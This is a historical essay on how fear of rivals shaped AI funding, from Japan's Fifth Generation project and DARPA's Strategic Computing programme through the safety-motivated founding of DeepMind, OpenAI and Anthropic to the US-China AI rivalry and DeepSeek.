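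The weak point in this argument is the step from needing knowledge to having to dominate the trade in it. A country can prosper from an industry it shares with others, and an institute that published its work in English was an unlikely means of shutting others out. But when the book appeared, many Americans had watched Japanese companies take customers from American car and electronics makers, and they had reason to think computers might be next. In the New York Times, Lehmann-Haupt (1983) wrote that the book "points with a trembling finger" at the Japanese plan.

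Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early conversation program ELIZA, reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books that October. One prediction he quoted was a "geriatric robot" that would keep old people company. According to Garvey, his main objection was that Simon and Newell had made nearly the same claims in 1958, and nobody had built such machines since. Feigenbaum and McCorduck replied in a letter to the magazine, calling Weizenbaum "the Torquemada of computing".

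McCarthy's review was friendlier. He agreed that expert systems would become more important and that American industry had serious weaknesses, but he disliked the suggestion that only one country's computer industry could survive. He also thought that giving machines common sense would need scientific discoveries, which nobody could schedule. He therefore considered the Apollo moon programme a bad model. Its managers knew roughly what they had to build and cut everything that did not contribute to it, whereas nobody in AI could yet tell which research would matter. McCarthy wanted researchers to propose their own goals and the government to fund the best proposals.

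### Rivals agree to do research together

American industry had begun to respond before the book came out. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at MIT, heard about the Japanese plan and wrote to the presidents of computer companies. "I got on the horn and started screaming," he recalled. Partly because of this, William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, convened eighteen industry leaders in Florida early in 1982. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), where researchers from competing companies would work together on software, computer design, chip packaging and computer-aided manufacturing.

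A company paid $150,000 to join MCC, a fee that later rose to $1 million, and then chose which research to support. Only the companies that supported a piece of research could use its patents for the first three years. MCC had nineteen members when it opened in September 1983, and Roland and Shiman report that $300 million went into it over the next eight years.

Competitors who cooperate risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids them to conspire against their customers and normally makes them pay three times the damage they cause. IBM and AT&T had both recently been through antitrust cases, and one historian of the industry believes that this is why they stayed out of MCC. In 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which cut the possible damages for joint research by two-thirds. By 1991 more than 173 research consortia had registered. The law came too late to explain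 why companies founded MCC, but it made such ventures safer to join. (AI companies ran into the same body of law in 2026, when some of them wanted to slow down together.)

### How DARPA used Japan

The idea for the largest American programme came from Robert Kahn, who had run DARPA's computing office since 1979. Kahn believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress and that universities had more talented researchers than the government was paying for. He took the idea to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as MITI was announcing its project. Cooper liked it. He came to believe the Japanese project was no great threat to the United States, but saw that it could help him get money from Congress.

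In a September 1982 DARPA proposal, Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, citing competition with Japan. He wrote that Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and might do the same in AI. Cooper then asked for clearer military uses, and the May 1983 draft named the Soviet Union as the rival instead of Japan.

Congress was more interested in Japan. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". Battista recommended spending much more than the $50 million that DARPA had requested for the first year. Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and found its researchers far behind and, in their opinion, on the wrong path, but they still used the threat to argue for funding. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper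 said later, adding that he had gone to Japan to gather material for this argument. President Reagan signed the funding into law in December 1983. DARPA called the programme Strategic Computing and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years.

Cooper was speaking years afterwards when he admitted using a fear that he did not share, but Kahn's 1982 draft shows that Japan was part of the case for the programme from the beginning. The programme also benefited from Reagan's military spending, which was already rising faster than under any previous president in peacetime.

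Europe planned to spend even more. Britain started the Alvey programme with $500 million, and the European Community started ESPRIT with $1.5 billion over five years. Garvey writes that the size of Strategic Computing inspired ESPRIT. Feigenbaum's research had helped to inspire the Japanese project, which he and McCorduck then used to argue for an American one. Their warning to Americans also sold in Britain. Birss reported in *Computers that think in Japanese?* that the electronics manufacturer Clive Sinclair called it "essential reading for anyone concerned with computers in Britain".

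The four Western programmes add up to about $3.3 billion, more than six times the budget of Japan's Fifth Generation project. The comparison is rough because much of the Western money went to chips and other computing research, and the Fifth Generation was only a small part of what Japan spent on computers.

### Where the American money went

The National Research Council gives these figures for federal spending on AI research, in millions of dollars:

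| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total without Strategic Computing | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| Applied research as a share of this | 22% | 33% | 40% | 48% | 46% |
| Total with Strategic Computing | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Applied research as a share of this | 58% | 60% | 68% | 67% | 69% |

Funding for basic research nearly doubled over these years, from $44.1 million to $86 million, but funding for applied research grew faster. Some of the shift occurred because officials counted all of Strategic Computing as applied, and the council calls such categories somewhat arbitrary. But the applied share also doubled outside the programme.

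Totals that include Strategic Computing overstate AI funding. The 1986 total includes $116 million for the programme, which Roland and Shiman give as its entire allocation for that year. Much of this money paid for chips and parallel computers. The programme's budget line for AI research was $19.8 million, although its military projects also paid for some AI.

Kahn and Cooper disagreed about how to use the money. Kahn wanted to strengthen research in general and see what uses came of it. He liked to compare research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, whose leaders could not have said in advance what they would find in the American West. Cooper was sure that Congress would not pay for this, so he insisted on three military products with a schedule for each: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy plan battles. About 60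 percent of the money went to industry, much of it to established defence contractors. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the software for IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, served on a Pentagon panel that reviewed the plan in 1984. He feared it would end up "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that nobody was ready to solve.

### The autonomous land vehicle

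The Army's vehicle illustrates how Cooper's approach affected research. The plan was for it to eventually drive 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, inspect a target and report what it had found. DARPA estimated that, for the vehicle to see well enough, its computer would have to carry out at least 10 billion instructions a second, whereas the computers of 1983 could carry out 30 to 40 million.

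Clinton Kelly, who managed the project, asked computer vision experts what they could achieve and by when. He "sort of added twenty percent" to their answers. They protested, and Kelly settled for a schedule that they still found too hard, though he thought it was too easy. In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle. The universities that were supposed to supply its vision software received their contracts later, mostly in 1985 or 1986. DARPA also added a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first scheduled one, perhaps to have something to show at congressional budget hearings.

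Martin Marietta therefore had to use what it could buy. The first version of the vehicle, a white box on eight wheels, followed a road in three steps:

1. The vision software looked for the edges of the road in pictures from a video camera and calculated a line of points along the middle.
2. The reasoning software compared this line with earlier ones. If the line seemed reliable, the software planned a path along it, and if not, it made up a path from stored data.
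3. The control software compared the path with the vehicle's actual position and steered.

In May 1985 the vehicle drove 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a walking pace. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before. The rules allowed the vehicle to drive without using its camera for a quarter of the distance, but it needed to do so for only 146 metres.

The engineers then found out how hard it is for a machine to see a road. The software worked on some days and failed on others. Errors came from shadows, patches of new asphalt, dirt from other vehicles' wheels and, in autumn, low sunlight glittering on pebbles in the road surface. The University of Maryland supplied one method after another for finding the road. The first sometimes produced a road that folded back underneath itself. The second assumed that the ground was flat, which made it fast but inaccurate.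 The third could handle hills but not curves, and the fourth could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

Martin Marietta faced a demonstration or review every few months, so it chose methods that would pass the next test on its own track near Denver. An observer from another contractor worried that the company was cutting corners, for instance by using the flat-ground method. The obstacle-avoidance software worked only on roads, so its makers could not test it in a parking lot.

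DARPA had also intended the vehicle for university researchers to try out new ideas, but they had little access to it. In the two months before one demonstration, Martin Marietta ran more than 400 tests. Charles Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon University feared that the programme's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos". With DARPA's support, he and his colleagues turned a van into a laboratory called Navlab and drove it around a park in Pittsburgh. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second.

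By November 1987 the Army's vehicle could average 14 kilometres an hour and steer around rubbish bins. The day after it demonstrated this, a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project. One of them, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, praised the engineers but said that they spent much of their time "shopping" for existing techniques to combine for the next demonstration. DARPA abandoned the schedule and in April 1988 cancelled the project, which had cost more than $13 million. The Army had never shown much interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and white.

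The deadlines affected how Martin Marietta used its time, but they do not explain why the vehicle fell so far short of the plan. Navlab's researchers had no such deadlines, and in 1991 they too concluded that no single vision system could handle every kind of road. The vehicle needed at least one discovery, and McCarthy had warned that nobody could schedule a discovery.

The Navy's system also had to produce something that worked, and it did much better. It ran on real data at Pacific Fleet headquarters, where officers tested each version and asked for changes. By 1987 it could do in ninety minutes a planning job that took the staff fifteen hours. The Navy wanted the system and helped to design it, while DARPA had designed the land vehicle largely without the Army. Planning which ships to send was also an easier problem than machine vision.

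### How the programmes ended

Strategic Computing began to lose funding in its third year, when Congress passed a law to force down the budget deficit. The administration had asked for $142 million for 1986, but only $104 million was effectively available. In the following years DARPA's managers became more interested in fast parallel computers for scientific calculation than in intelligent machines. They moved the work into a new government programme for high-performance computing, and Strategic Computing had faded away by 1993. It had spent almost exactly the $1 billion it had promised, and Congress never asked what had happened to the goal of machine intelligence.

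Strategic Computing left several useful results. Speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, and in 1986 DARPA gave the first of several contracts to Dragon Systems, which in 1997 released a program that let people dictate without pausing between words. Software for planning military transport helped in the Gulf War of 1991. Some people say this software was worth everything the programme had spent on AI, though this is hard to check. Carnegie Mellon had five Navlab vehicles by 1995. One of them, an Army truck, reached 100 kilometres an hour on the highway using neural networks, a method of learning from examples that Strategic Computing had discounted.

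The Fifth Generation project was a bet that ordinary computers would always be too slow for AI. American companies such as Symbolics made the same bet and sold expensive machines designed for LISP, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Within a few years, general-purpose workstations from Sun and other companies were cheaper and easier to program, and the market for LISP machines collapsed. The Japanese companies wanted to switch to workstations, but MITI's officials preferred the original plan, partly because taxpayers and the finance ministry wanted, in Callon's words, "to see something in metal in return for their yen". The project added to Japan's expertise in computing, but the American lead in AI and software grew during it.

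Alvey had finished by 1990, ESPRIT continued in further phases until 1998, and MCC closed in 2000. Garvey complains that American computer scientists called the Fifth Generation a failure without holding the Western programmes to the same standard.

### Whether AI needed a threat

Garvey uses this history to argue that a threat can attract funding after promises have failed. After the disappointments of the 1970s, Feigenbaum could not raise money by promising that AI would benefit the United States, so he described what it would do for Japan. Cooper's success with Congress is the best evidence for this argument. Garvey also quotes someone at a 1985 conference who said Strategic Computing was already a success because "we've got the money."

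AI might have boomed in the 1980s whatever Japan did. McCarthy wrote in 1983 that expert systems were beginning to produce "results that companies will pay money for". Sales at Symbolics and similar companies were booming by the early 1980s, before Strategic Computing had spent anything. *Thinking About Thinking* (Johnson, 1984) describes companies such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp already showing commercial products at that year's AI convention. Government spending on AI outside Strategic Computing nearly tripled between 1984 and 1988, although fear of Japan may have contributed to that increase too.

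These two explanations are hard to separate, because the public and private money mixed. The National Research Council found that Strategic Computing attracted much industry investment and venture capital to AI, and DARPA gave contracts to both Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. The dates suggest that a smaller boom would have happened anyway. Customers were buying expert systems before Congress voted any money, and Kahn wanted a large programme because of what he thought researchers could do. Fear of Japan probably led the government to contribute more, and sooner. It is less likely to have affected what the researchers worked on, since Kahn had chosen the fields, and Cooper added the military products because Congress and the armed services wanted to see a return.

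Garvey's argument also overstates how independent the Japanese threat was of AI's promise. Fear of a Japanese thinking machine depended on the belief that someone could build one within ten years. Expert systems had made this believable again, and DARPA still had to promise Congress three products of its own. By the late 1980s, many buyers had found that expert systems were brittle, meaning that a small change in the facts or in working practice could make them useless. Confidence and funding fell again, in what Garvey counts as the second AI winter. Americans were still worried about Japanese industry, but that was no reason to keep buying LISP machines when a workstation could do the same job for less.

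## Fear of catastrophe as a reason to build AI first, 2000 to 2021

Between 2000 and 2021, people who worried about a technological catastrophe founded the Singularity Institute, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to develop advanced AI. The founders relied on private money, and they more often saw a company as their rival than a country.

### The argument

Their reasoning differed in detail, but most of it fits this outline:

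1. Someone will build powerful AI, whatever any one group decides.
2. Whoever builds it first will have a large say in what happens next.
3. A careless builder could cause a disaster.
4. A careful group could get there first without becoming careless.
5. Careful people should therefore try to build it first.

The first four steps are empirical claims, and the argument needs all of them. Even if someone will eventually build powerful AI, a new group with money and talent may bring the date forward, which leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. The second step depends on how long a lead lasts. If Arbel and Tokson are right that knowledge of how to build AI leaks quickly, a careless builder may follow the careful one within months, and the disaster is still possible.

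The third step supports the conclusion only if care would make a difference. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, careful people would fail too. The fourth step is doubtful because care takes time and nearly every group believes it is the careful one. The conclusion also assumes that a private group may take this risk on behalf of everyone else, which is a moral judgement that evidence can't settle.

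### Racing against nanotechnology

The first of the four organisations grew out of concern about a different danger, nanotechnology, which is the building of machines out of individual molecules. In January 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher aged 20, published *The Plan to Singularity*, which set out how to create an intelligence greater than any human's, an event he called the Singularity (Yudkowsky, 2000). He expected nanotechnology to lead to weapons that could wipe out humanity. He thought that, at the current rate of progress, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010 and AI in about 2020, and he wanted to reverse the order by finishing AI by 2010, or preferably 2005.

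His plan was to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. He doubted that a single team could work fast enough, so he proposed to give away the basic software as a tool for finding programming errors, in the hope that companies would see a profit in it and develop it further. He guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to start. He also wrote that supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI, or evade the regulations if they passed.

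Yudkowsky did not yet think that AI itself was dangerous. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, a later essay about his mistakes, he recalled that the whole idea had been to get "any superintelligence, as fast as possible". The nanotechnological weapons that made him hurry have still not appeared. He had based his deadline on experts' guesses, which he moved earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments.

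The Singularity Institute opened on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the institute's later name). Yudkowsky soon began to study how to give an AI good values, which he called the problem of Friendly AI. He dropped the idea of giving the software away but still planned to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. He changed his reasons for the plan several times before he questioned the need to hurry.

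### Yudkowsky changes his mind

In late 2002 Yudkowsky concluded that the AI he had first proposed in 1997 would have killed everyone if it had worked at all, and he decided that he was not ready to build an AI. When he urged other researchers to work on safety, they often answered that less careful projects would then overtake them. Yudkowsky (2008) admitted in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he used to say this himself. He had since realised that he was "not being graded on a curve", meaning that even the best project available could still be fatal. He suspected that researchers found it much easier to imagine headlines about a rival's success than to imagine that their own mistake might kill six billion people.

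Shane Legg, a researcher from New Zealand, disagreed in the comments under the essay. He expected solving Friendly AI to take longer than building the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do practically any intellectual task a human can. Anyone who insisted on solving safety first would probably come second and have little effect on the future. Legg also thought people who studied safety without a concrete design would miss important things. Yudkowsky replied that safety was part of the design problem, and that nobody could understand the problem properly while worrying about rivals and time.

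Another commenter, Carl Shulman, thought it could make sense for a project to drop some precautions in order to beat a more reckless one, but warned that people apply this reasoning in a biased way. A project that trusts its own judgement can easily overlook how its rival will respond, as an invented example shows. Suppose a careful project has a 10 percent risk of causing a disaster, its careless rival has a 50 percent risk, and the careful project has a one-in-five chance of finishing first. The total risk is 42 percent. If the careful project cuts corners, it might double its own risk to 20 percent but raise its chance of winning to one half. The total risk then falls to 35 percent, so cutting corners seems justified. But if the rival responds by hurrying too, and its risk rises to 70 percent, the total becomes 45 percent, which is worse than at the start.

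Legg was right that others would build powerful AI before Yudkowsky's institute had solved the safety problem, and he later helped build it at DeepMind, which he co-founded in 2010.

### DeepMind and its sale to Google

In 2009 Legg said he would prefer an organisation that funded several promising teams, dropped those that made no progress, and developed general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team came close to AGI, it would prioritise making the team's design as safe as possible. A year later he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

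Legg spoke openly about his fears. He told TIME that he would often bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, at a time when many found the subject "completely bonkers". NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* reported that in 2011 he called AI the "number 1 risk for this century" and said that human extinction would probably happen eventually. At the end of that year he thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025. Someone with these beliefs could see a reason to help build it, but Legg's fears alone do not explain why DeepMind's other founders and its investors took part.

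Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $500 million. NZEdge noted that Google agreed to an unusual condition of the sale, which was to set up a board to review the safety and ethics of AI. DeepMind's founders must have cared about this to ask for it. But the board could restrain Google only if it had the power to block projects, and Google's promise to create it did not guarantee that power. The sale also alarmed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, because it joined one of the leading AGI teams to a company that already had far more computing power than any other AI developer.

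### OpenAI's founding emails

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" that would own the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

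In June Altman proposed a mission of creating the first general AI and using it to give individuals more power, with safety as "a first-class requirement". In November, in an email that OpenAI has since published, he planned a bylaw requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk was more worried about money. He thought that announcing $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, so he wanted to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not give.

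OpenAI opened as a nonprofit that December, and its founders felt the competition at once. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He guessed that its chance of creating what he called a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. He added that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, much as General Groves had reasoned about the German bomb. DeepMind did not build AGI in that time, but this is only weak evidence against an estimate of around 10 percent.

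By July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, believed that progress depended mainly on computing power. He estimated that Google's main AI team had around 100,000 graphics chips, the processors used to train AI. He told Musk that building safe AGI would take large amounts of money. When China announced a plan that month to lead the world in AI by 2030, Musk wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and called this another possible reason to change course.

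The founders discussed setting up a company that could raise money from investors. Musk wanted more than half of the shares and initial control, which he said he would soon give up. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote to him in September that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared his fear that Hassabis might become a dictator, but that the new company could give Musk the same power. They also admitted that the prospect of financial return had been driving their own decisions. Musk answered that they should either leave or keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. He left the board in 2018. A year later OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023.

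### What the trial added

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had helped fund. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

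At trial, Musk traced OpenAI's founding to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of AI. He said that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that he had wanted a "counterpoint" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (Fortune, 2026).

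OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk's real concern was winning the race with Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Savitt spent hours suggesting that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. The judge also remarked that Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023 despite the risks he described.

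The early emails are better evidence of motive than this testimony, because the people who wrote them were not yet trying to win a case. They partly support both sides, showing that Musk privately feared what DeepMind might do and that he also wanted control. The two motives are compatible, since someone who believes that the first AGI will decide the future has a strong reason to want to be in charge of it.

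### Anthropic

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, with Dario Amodei as chief executive. His fullest account of the reasons, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came five years later, when he had a large company to defend. In it he argues that the danger of AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and is not a fixed chance of disaster like a roll of the dice. In his view, a company that did these things well could publish its methods and win over recruits and customers, which would lead competitors to copy it. He calls this a "race to the top".

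Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says Anthropic does not have to finish first, so his case does not need the strongest form of the argument's second step. But he also writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He opposes stopping AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first, so being first still matters in his argument, but for countries rather than companies.

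### Whether worry about AI sped it up

If these founders made powerful AI arrive sooner, their fear helped to create the danger they were trying to avoid. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind to get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was not a neutral judge, because his company had released ChatGPT two months earlier.

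OpenAI made researchers more expensive. On the day of its launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000, to $275,000. Two months later Musk told Brockman to offer even more. Much of this competition only moved people from one laboratory to another, which need not increase the total amount of research. But OpenAI also gave Google another competitor to worry about, and Musk encouraged the team to recruit talented people who had not finished their degrees.

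Musk gave OpenAI $38 million over several years, and Microsoft later invested more than 300 times as much. Microsoft wanted a commercial return and might otherwise have spent the money on other AI work. Still, a nonprofit founded out of fear had assembled the team that Microsoft chose to back, and that team's ChatGPT set off the investment boom that began in late 2022.

The laboratories also learned from each other's publications. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to train simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles. That year Paul Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others at the two laboratories published a way to train AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They intended it partly as safety research, because it let people show a system what they wanted without writing down an exact goal. OpenAI later used the method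 to make ChatGPT helpful enough for a mass audience.

Defenders of these companies have a good case when they reply that others would have built powerful AI anyway. Google and Facebook were already paying some researchers more than $700,000 a year in 2016, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. Sutskever himself thought the basic ideas were decades old and had only lacked fast enough computers. AI probably would not have stalled without OpenAI, but it might have arrived later or with fewer companies competing to build it. OpenAI is the strongest example of acceleration, because its founders set out to give Google a competitor and succeeded.

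The belief that careful people should build AI also tends to produce more AI companies, each of which gives the others another reason to hurry. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI because they did not trust Google with AGI, even though DeepMind's founders had asked for a safety board. Amodei and his colleagues then left OpenAI to start their own company, and Musk responded to OpenAI's success by founding xAI.

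Another defence is that safety researchers need the most capable models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Legg made a related point in 2008, when he doubted that anyone could solve safety without a concrete design.

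This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to advanced models, but not necessarily to work for a company that is trying to build the next one. It also makes timing more important. Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and now wants to slow down so that researchers can use it. If models become useful to study only shortly before they become dangerous, competition that shortens this period does harm, even when the competitors try to be careful.

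## AlphaGo, DeepSeek and the rivalry between the United States and China

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go, by four games to one. In May 2017, at a tournament in China, it beat Ke Jie, the best player in the world. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Americans with its model R1, and that July the White House published a plan to win the AI race. Much of the response in both countries was under way before these events, although each plan looks like a reaction to the event before it.

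### The Go matches and the 2017 plan

AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. A search procedure used both to look ahead, and the program improved by playing against itself. In 2014, people still thought this level of play was ten years away.

The Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of their champion's defeat. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017), citing the New York Times, called the result a "Sputnik moment" for China. According to Quartz, the newspaper's sources were two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI and who said that the Go defeats had played a role in the plan. Both articles therefore rely on the same two people. They were in a position to know, but "a role" could be large or small.

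There is better evidence in what Chinese scientists had already proposed. Yunhe Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, urged China to invest in five fields: big data, crowd intelligence, the combined analysis of text, images and sound, cooperation between people and machines, and autonomous systems. All five reappeared in the government's plan a year later, and Pan became head of its advisory committee, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He did mention AlphaGo, as a breakthrough that had raised expectations. But he gave more space to the spread of sensors and the internet, to demand from Chinese cities and factories, and to the roughly 140 AI start-ups that American technology companies had bought since 2011. (He also listed Japan's Fifth Generation project among the failures that China should learn from.)

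The Chinese government had been spending on AI for some time. In May 2016 it issued the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, which carried out a campaign from the year before. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* reported that, when Ke Jie played, the government had already pledged about $15 billion for the AI industry by 2018. A New York Times article from the month of the match, quoted in Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?*, described another multibillion-dollar initiative that was nearly ready. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that ministries, provinces and cities such as Shanghai and Tianjin had already announced their own AI policies.

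The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the new plan on 8 July 2017, six weeks after Ke Jie's defeat, so that match almost certainly came too late to affect much more than the publicity. Lee Sedol's defeat, sixteen months before the plan, is a more plausible influence because it came before Pan's proposal.

Fear of rivals does appear in the plan, but the rivals are governments. In the text that DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) provides, the State Council wrote that the major developed countries were issuing AI strategies and "trying to seize the initiative", and that China had to do the same to protect its security. It admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory and algorithms and was behind in high-end chips. It also gave reasons that had nothing to do with foreigners, including slower economic growth and an ageing population. The chapter on China's strategic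 situation does not mention Go. It set these targets:

| Year | Position in the world | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | More than 150 billion yuan | More than 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | More than 400 billion yuan | More than 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's "primary AI innovation center" | More than 1 trillion yuan (about $160 billion) | More than 10 trillion yuan |

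Some of the plan's translators also analysed it in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). They saw dozens of aims in the plan but no single goal equivalent to the moon landing. They thought the government cared mostly about problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare and traffic in big cities. They also saw a bureaucratic motive, since the Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence and AI gave it a way to stay relevant.

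### What Chinese cities spent

China's central government largely paid for the country's high-speed railways, which cost around $360 billion, but it left local officials to choose and fund AI projects. MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) calls the national AI plan a "wish list", with hundreds of items from smart fisheries to brain-inspired chips. The Communist Party promotes local officials partly on their results, so a mayor seeking promotion could pick an item from the list and pay for it.

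A police bureau in one Beijing district spent 2.75 million yuan ($437,000) on software for tracking people with security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into a venture capital fund for AI. In May 2018 Tianjin announced funds worth 100 billion yuan, according to Reuters' *China's city of Tianjin to set up $16-billion artificial intelligence fund* (2018). Global Trade Alert lists a $15 billion fund in Shanghai from the same year.

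Together, the two largest funds would exceed the national government's pledge of $15 billion. But these are the sums that cities announced, and nobody seems to have a reliable total of what they spent. MacroPolo expected tens of billions of dollars to be lost to waste and corruption.

Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology investor, writes in *AI Superpowers* that Chinese venture capitalists responded to the plan with record sums, and provided 48 percent of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups in 2017. But the plan came out in the second half of that year, so investors must have committed much of this money before it was published.

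### The American reply

Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, cited the Chinese plan as proof that China might overtake the United States. In 2017 Sam Altman, who wanted billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch". The New Yorker reported the episode, and Transformer recounts it in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

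President Trump launched the American AI Initiative in 2019 and updated the government's research strategy for AI. In *The Pandemic's Prod* (2021), US Navy captain Mark Nicholson describes both as a response to China's plan, but he also shows how little this resembled the response to Sputnik. Research and development took up 11.7 percent of the federal budget in 1965 and 2.8 percent in 2019.

Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Schmidt as chairman and many members from the technology industry. In its final report in 2021, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." It asked for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the armed forces and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

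The government followed some of this advice. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, still less than half of what the commission wanted. These figures are well below one estimate of $5 billion for 2020, presumably because they leave out AI inside other programmes. The advice on exports had more effect. In October 2022, President Biden restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

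Companies that warned about China also benefited from the spending. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. The company's financial interest does not make the warning false. The commission's concern about China was easier to defend than Altman's claim because China had published its ambitions.

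After ChatGPT appeared, Biden's advisers grew more afraid that China would build AGI first and gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Two months earlier, a congressional commission on relations with China had recommended that the government set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

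Schmidt and Wang were among those who had done most to warn Washington about China, but they opposed this idea because they thought an all-out race was too dangerous. In March 2025, they and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that if the United States tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, China would respond, possibly with a cyberattack. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* quotes their paper.

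### DeepSeek and Stargate

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration. The company had reported spending less than $6 million on computing for the final training of the model R1 was built on, not counting earlier research. On 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day.

Investors sold because they thought good AI might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips. Their fear was about profits, and it was a reason to spend less on AI. People in Washington drew the opposite conclusion. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said R1 showed that the president had been right to cancel Biden's order on AI safety, which had "hamstrung American AI companies".

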